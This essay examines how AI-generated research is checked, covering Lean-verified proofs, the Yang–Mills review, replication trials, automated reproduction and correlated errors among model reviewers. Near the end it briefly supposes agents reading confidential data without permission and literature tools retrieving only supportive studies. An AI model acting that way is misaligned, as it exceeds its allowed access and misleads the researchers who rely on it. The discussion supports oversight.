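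Novaknown describes another gap, which affected both companies. The papers gave running times for an ordinary computer, while the Lean proofs used a simpler theoretical machine. Carlos Toledo, who was independently replicating the results, pointed this out on the day of the release. On 6 November he reported that he had closed the gap with further checks, though some connecting steps remained in prose. Experts often skip such steps because they seem obvious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example from another proof, in which the author did not mention that a computer could combine a few simple operations quickly, but proving this in Lean turned out to be very complicated.

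OpenAI approached a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, to check its proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written proof was 1,147 pages long. In Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee explains that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced.

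The committee at first found the formal theorem "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. To simplify, if five properties define a theory and a theorem requires only four, someone could prove the theorem by constructing a different theory that lacks the fifth. The committee wrote stronger tests and accepted the proof after the submission passed them. It also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which proof checkers don't test for.

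The committee had kept the material private during its review, which caused controversy. Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay, so that a proof can appear with an explanation of what it establishes. But they thought the physics community should set that policy, not the group applying it. On 25 November they released the rest of OpenAI's material, with each item marked as unassessed.

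### Whether people need to understand the proof

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think this kind of verification misses the point. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and generalising its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton call OpenAI's 722 papers industrial pollution because people don't have enough attention to work out which ones matter. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results verified in Lean, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them.

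Experts quickly checked OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another simpler proof a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. But more than 800 papers had relied on that hypothesis or a stronger one, so experts had good reason to drop their other work. Few of the other results in OpenAI's release will get the same attention.

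DeMillo and Lipton are probably right that attention is now the scarcest resource, but the shortage affects understanding more than correctness. If an expert has checked the formal statement, other mathematicians can safely use a theorem whose proof nobody has read, but they will not learn why the theorem is true or which of the proof's methods might work elsewhere.

### Rerunning the data and code

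Most research doesn't involve proving theorems, but other researchers can often rerun its code and check for errors that rerunning it would only repeat. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether ChatGPT helps with these tasks. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce results from leading social science journals, find coding errors and propose robustness checks.

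| Team | Reproduction rate | Coding errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | The most major errors |
| AI-assisted: ChatGPT as a collaborator | 91% | Significantly fewer major errors than human-only teams |
| AI-led: ChatGPT with minimal human oversight | 37% | Fewer errors of every kind than the other teams |

The AI-led teams also took longer and proposed weaker robustness checks. If the three groups were about the same size, each had roughly 34 teams, so the gap between 94% and 91% amounts to about one team. The trial therefore can't rule out that assistance makes reproduction somewhat easier or harder. The gap of more than 50 points for the AI-led teams is far too large to be due to chance.

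It is more worrying that the assisted teams found fewer major errors, because they had people to do the checking. They may have looked less carefully at code that ChatGPT had already approved, but the reproduction rates and error counts can't show whether this was the reason.

The models in the trial are now old. The teams must have used ChatGPT from 2025 or earlier, because *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of the results from 2025. Brodeur and colleagues describe the AI-led result as probably a lower bound on what AI can do. Newer agents, given the original code for a study of immigration, matched every published figure except a misprint. However, that was one study, and it didn't test whether agents could find mistakes in the code.

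Kubota and colleagues built a system to reproduce published analyses from the data without the original code. A model reads the article and the guide to the dataset, then lists the variables, the sample and the treatment of missing values. It writes code to repeat the analysis, and the system runs it. The model then scores how closely the results match the published table, from 0 to 100. If the score is below 95, the model lists the differences and revises the code, while the system keeps the best attempt. The prototype reproduced key results of a 1996 sociology paper, though a single paper can't establish a success rate.

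When the system fails, the list of differences may reveal an error or an unexplained choice in the paper. Success is harder to interpret, because the system keeps revising its code until the numbers match. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential claim that economic growth was sharply lower in countries with debts above 90% of national income. A later replication by a graduate student and colleagues showed that the result depended on a spreadsheet error, the exclusion of some available data and an unusual way of weighting countries. An automated system that left out the same data would score higher for reproducing the mistake, so someone would still have to read its code. Hiding the published numbers from the model until it had finished the first version of its code would also make a match more convincing.

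Some checks require neither code nor data. Kubota and colleagues mention GRIM, which tests whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 people each choose a whole number from 1 to 7, their total is also a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05, and a reported average of 3.47 can't be right. But an average of 3.45 could come from invented participants, and neither GRIM nor an exact rerun of the analysis would reveal this.

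### Looking up the references

A citation checker searches databases for each reference, as the audits of fake references did, so it makes only limited use of a model. But even a low rate of false alarms per reference can lead to warnings on a large share of papers.

In the study of 111 million references, 1.54% still had no match after two database searches. Papers had about 44 references each, so if the unmatched ones were spread evenly,

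1 − (1 − 0.0154)⁴⁴ ≈ 0.50

and about half of all papers would contain at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain papers, which would lower this figure, but an editor who rejected every paper with a warning would still reject many honest authors.

Commercial tools also need a person to confirm their warnings. When *Nature* checked the 100 papers that Grounded AI's tool ranked as most suspicious, between 22% and 35% of the warnings were wrong, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. The share of wrong warnings would presumably be higher among lower-ranked papers.

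An editor could ask the authors for a link to the cited work or a copy of its first page instead of investigating each warning. Authors who have read it can do this in a minute. Someone would still have to judge whether the work supports the claim.

### A second model as reviewer

People sometimes leave such judgements to another model. According to Novaknown, Anthropic stated that AI models had written its Lean proof about 3-SAT and that "other instances of the same models" had reviewed it. The risk was limited because Lean checked every step of the formal proof, so the models' review mattered mainly for checking that the Lean statement matched the paper. Lean can't check the argument in an ordinary empirical study, so a reviewing model could miss an error in any part of it.

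Suppose a model makes 100 errors and each reviewer normally catches 80% of them. Two reviewers who miss errors independently will leave 4. But if the reviewers are copies of the same model and share the misunderstanding behind half of the errors, they will miss those 50 no matter how many copies check the work.

| Number of reviewers | Errors left, independent reviewers | Errors left, reviewers who share half of the misunderstandings |
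|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 52 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 50 |

Checking a result with another company's model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. One problem required the agents to adapt a published calculation from five dimensions to four. The agents running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and on GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without web access, the agents running on Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all calculated lengths where the problem called for areas. An agent that made one of these mistakes might well have approved the same mistake in another agent's answer.

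The reviewer's ability also matters. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, and no other agent solved the remaining one. It would therefore have been a good reviewer for the weaker agents, but they could have added little to its work.

A second model may be more useful if it solves the problem itself before seeing the first answer. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong and a person should investigate. Both may be wrong even when they agree, so a few of those cases are worth checking too. A reviewer that sees only a summary, without the logs and code, is at a greater disadvantage, as with the steered analyses of disputed questions.

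### When the reference answer is wrong

Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had failed several more problems. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

The team had tried to make the marking objective. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, and asking a model to judge whether two formulas are equal would have introduced another source of error. The problems therefore specified values for all the quantities, so that the answer was a number or sequence of numbers. Two prompts still didn't fully specify their conventions, and the team had to accept more than one answer.

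A comparison like this can reveal an expert's error only when the model disagrees with the expert. If both make the same mistake, the wrong answer counts as correct. This could have happened here, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. Numerical agreement alone also doesn't establish that an analytical argument is valid, as *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns.

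Errors in the reference answers can make a good model look worse than it is. Suppose a model labels 98% of comments correctly as hostile or harmless, human coders label 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932

The model appears to be only 93% accurate, even though it makes fewer mistakes than the coders. To find out which labels are wrong, a researcher could give another expert the comments on which the model and the coders disagreed, without revealing which label came from the model. She should also include some comments on which they agreed, or she will miss the errors they share.

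### Laboratory confirmation

Researchers need an experiment to determine whether a new compound forms or an enzyme cuts DNA. The result doesn't depend on a model's output, but the experiment takes materials, equipment and skilled people. Weeks after Anthropic's agents found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, nobody knew what it did.

Researchers therefore have to choose which predictions to test. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 catalysts and a laboratory can test only 20. Testing the 20 that the agent ranks highest gives the best chance of finding a useful one, if the ranking is any good. But even if 15 of them work, the researchers know very little about the other 980.

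Testing 20 catalysts chosen at random would tell the researchers more about the whole list. If all 20 failed, the researchers could be fairly confident that fewer than 14% of the catalysts work, because at a success rate of 14% the chance of 20 failures is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. To lower that limit to 5% of the catalysts, they would need about 60 failures without a success. A paper that describes 1,000 "discoveries" should therefore state how many the laboratory tested and how the researchers chose them.

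Letting an agent run the experiments could make testing cheaper, but it requires other checks. The agent has to stay within temperature limits and handle toxic materials safely, because a mistake could injure someone before anyone reads the result.

### What scientists want to check themselves

Scientists care about more than whether the final answer is right, according to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). Ai2, an institute that develops open AI models, interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Several said they checked a model's answers against the original publications instead of trusting its summaries. They worried about subtle errors in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

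To catch one-sided retrieval, a researcher has to find out what the agent left out, which is much harder than checking what it included. In the tone study, she could check every paper in the agent's summary and find no errors, without learning that three other papers had found no link between tone and profit. To find those papers, she would have to run her own search, or at least ask the agent specifically for contrary evidence. Ai2 suggests testing whether literature tools overlook such evidence.

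The interviews also suggested that researchers need to know whether an agent followed the requested method and which files it opened. A correct result may still be unusable if the agent read confidential data without permission. Ai2 grouped the researchers' concerns into five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

Some of the researchers worried about their own skills. An early-career biologist deliberately limited AI use while learning techniques to teach to future students, and another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing. These concerns matter for checking too, because someone who has never done an analysis by hand will find it harder to notice when an agent does it badly. Seventeen people from an existing network of survey participants can't represent scientists in general,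 but their concerns suggest what a checking procedure might need to cover.

### The cost of producing and checking

Kubota and colleagues warn of a "verification bottleneck" if AI reduces the effort needed to produce papers faster than it reduces the effort needed to check them. The size of the problem depends on the kind of result.

| Result | Cost of producing it | Cost of checking it |
|---|---|---|
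| One of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers | About three hours of a model's time | With complete Lean code, computing time and an expert's reading of the statement; without it, an expert's reading of the whole proof |
| The Yang–Mills proof | 1,147 pages written by a model | Several weeks' work by five experts, even with a Lean proof |
| A theoretical physics calculation | Under $3 on average with GPT-6 Astra | Almost nothing if the answer is known; otherwise up to a day or so for a leading expert |
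| A set of 100 regressions on existing data | $1.68 in the immigration experiment | In the randomised trial, the work of a team of about three researchers per study |
| A list of 44 references | Seconds | About an hour and a half at two minutes each |
| The CRISPR-like enzyme system | 21 hours for about 950 agents | Laboratory work that had not established its function weeks later |

Formal proof is the clearest case in which AI has also made checking easier. Lee describes the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a large group of mathematicians formalised a proof by Peter Scholze because he wanted to be sure it was correct. The work took from December 2020 to July 2022. Models can now write much longer formal proofs, which shifts some of the burden to computers. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to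 check it on a personal machine, and needing to borrow one from Anthropic with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The physics calculations are more typical. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, even a one-hour check costs more than 30 times as much as the answer. Having Claude Opus 5.5 also solve the problem would cost about $5, based on its average in the same test. That is cheap enough to do for every problem, and the expert could then focus on those where the two agents disagree and a random sample of the rest.

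Researchers can also make their results easier for others to check. According to Novaknown, the first version of OpenAI's 3-SAT paper was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it before outside experts began examining it. Anthropic kept the file with its formal statement short so that readers could compare it with the paper.
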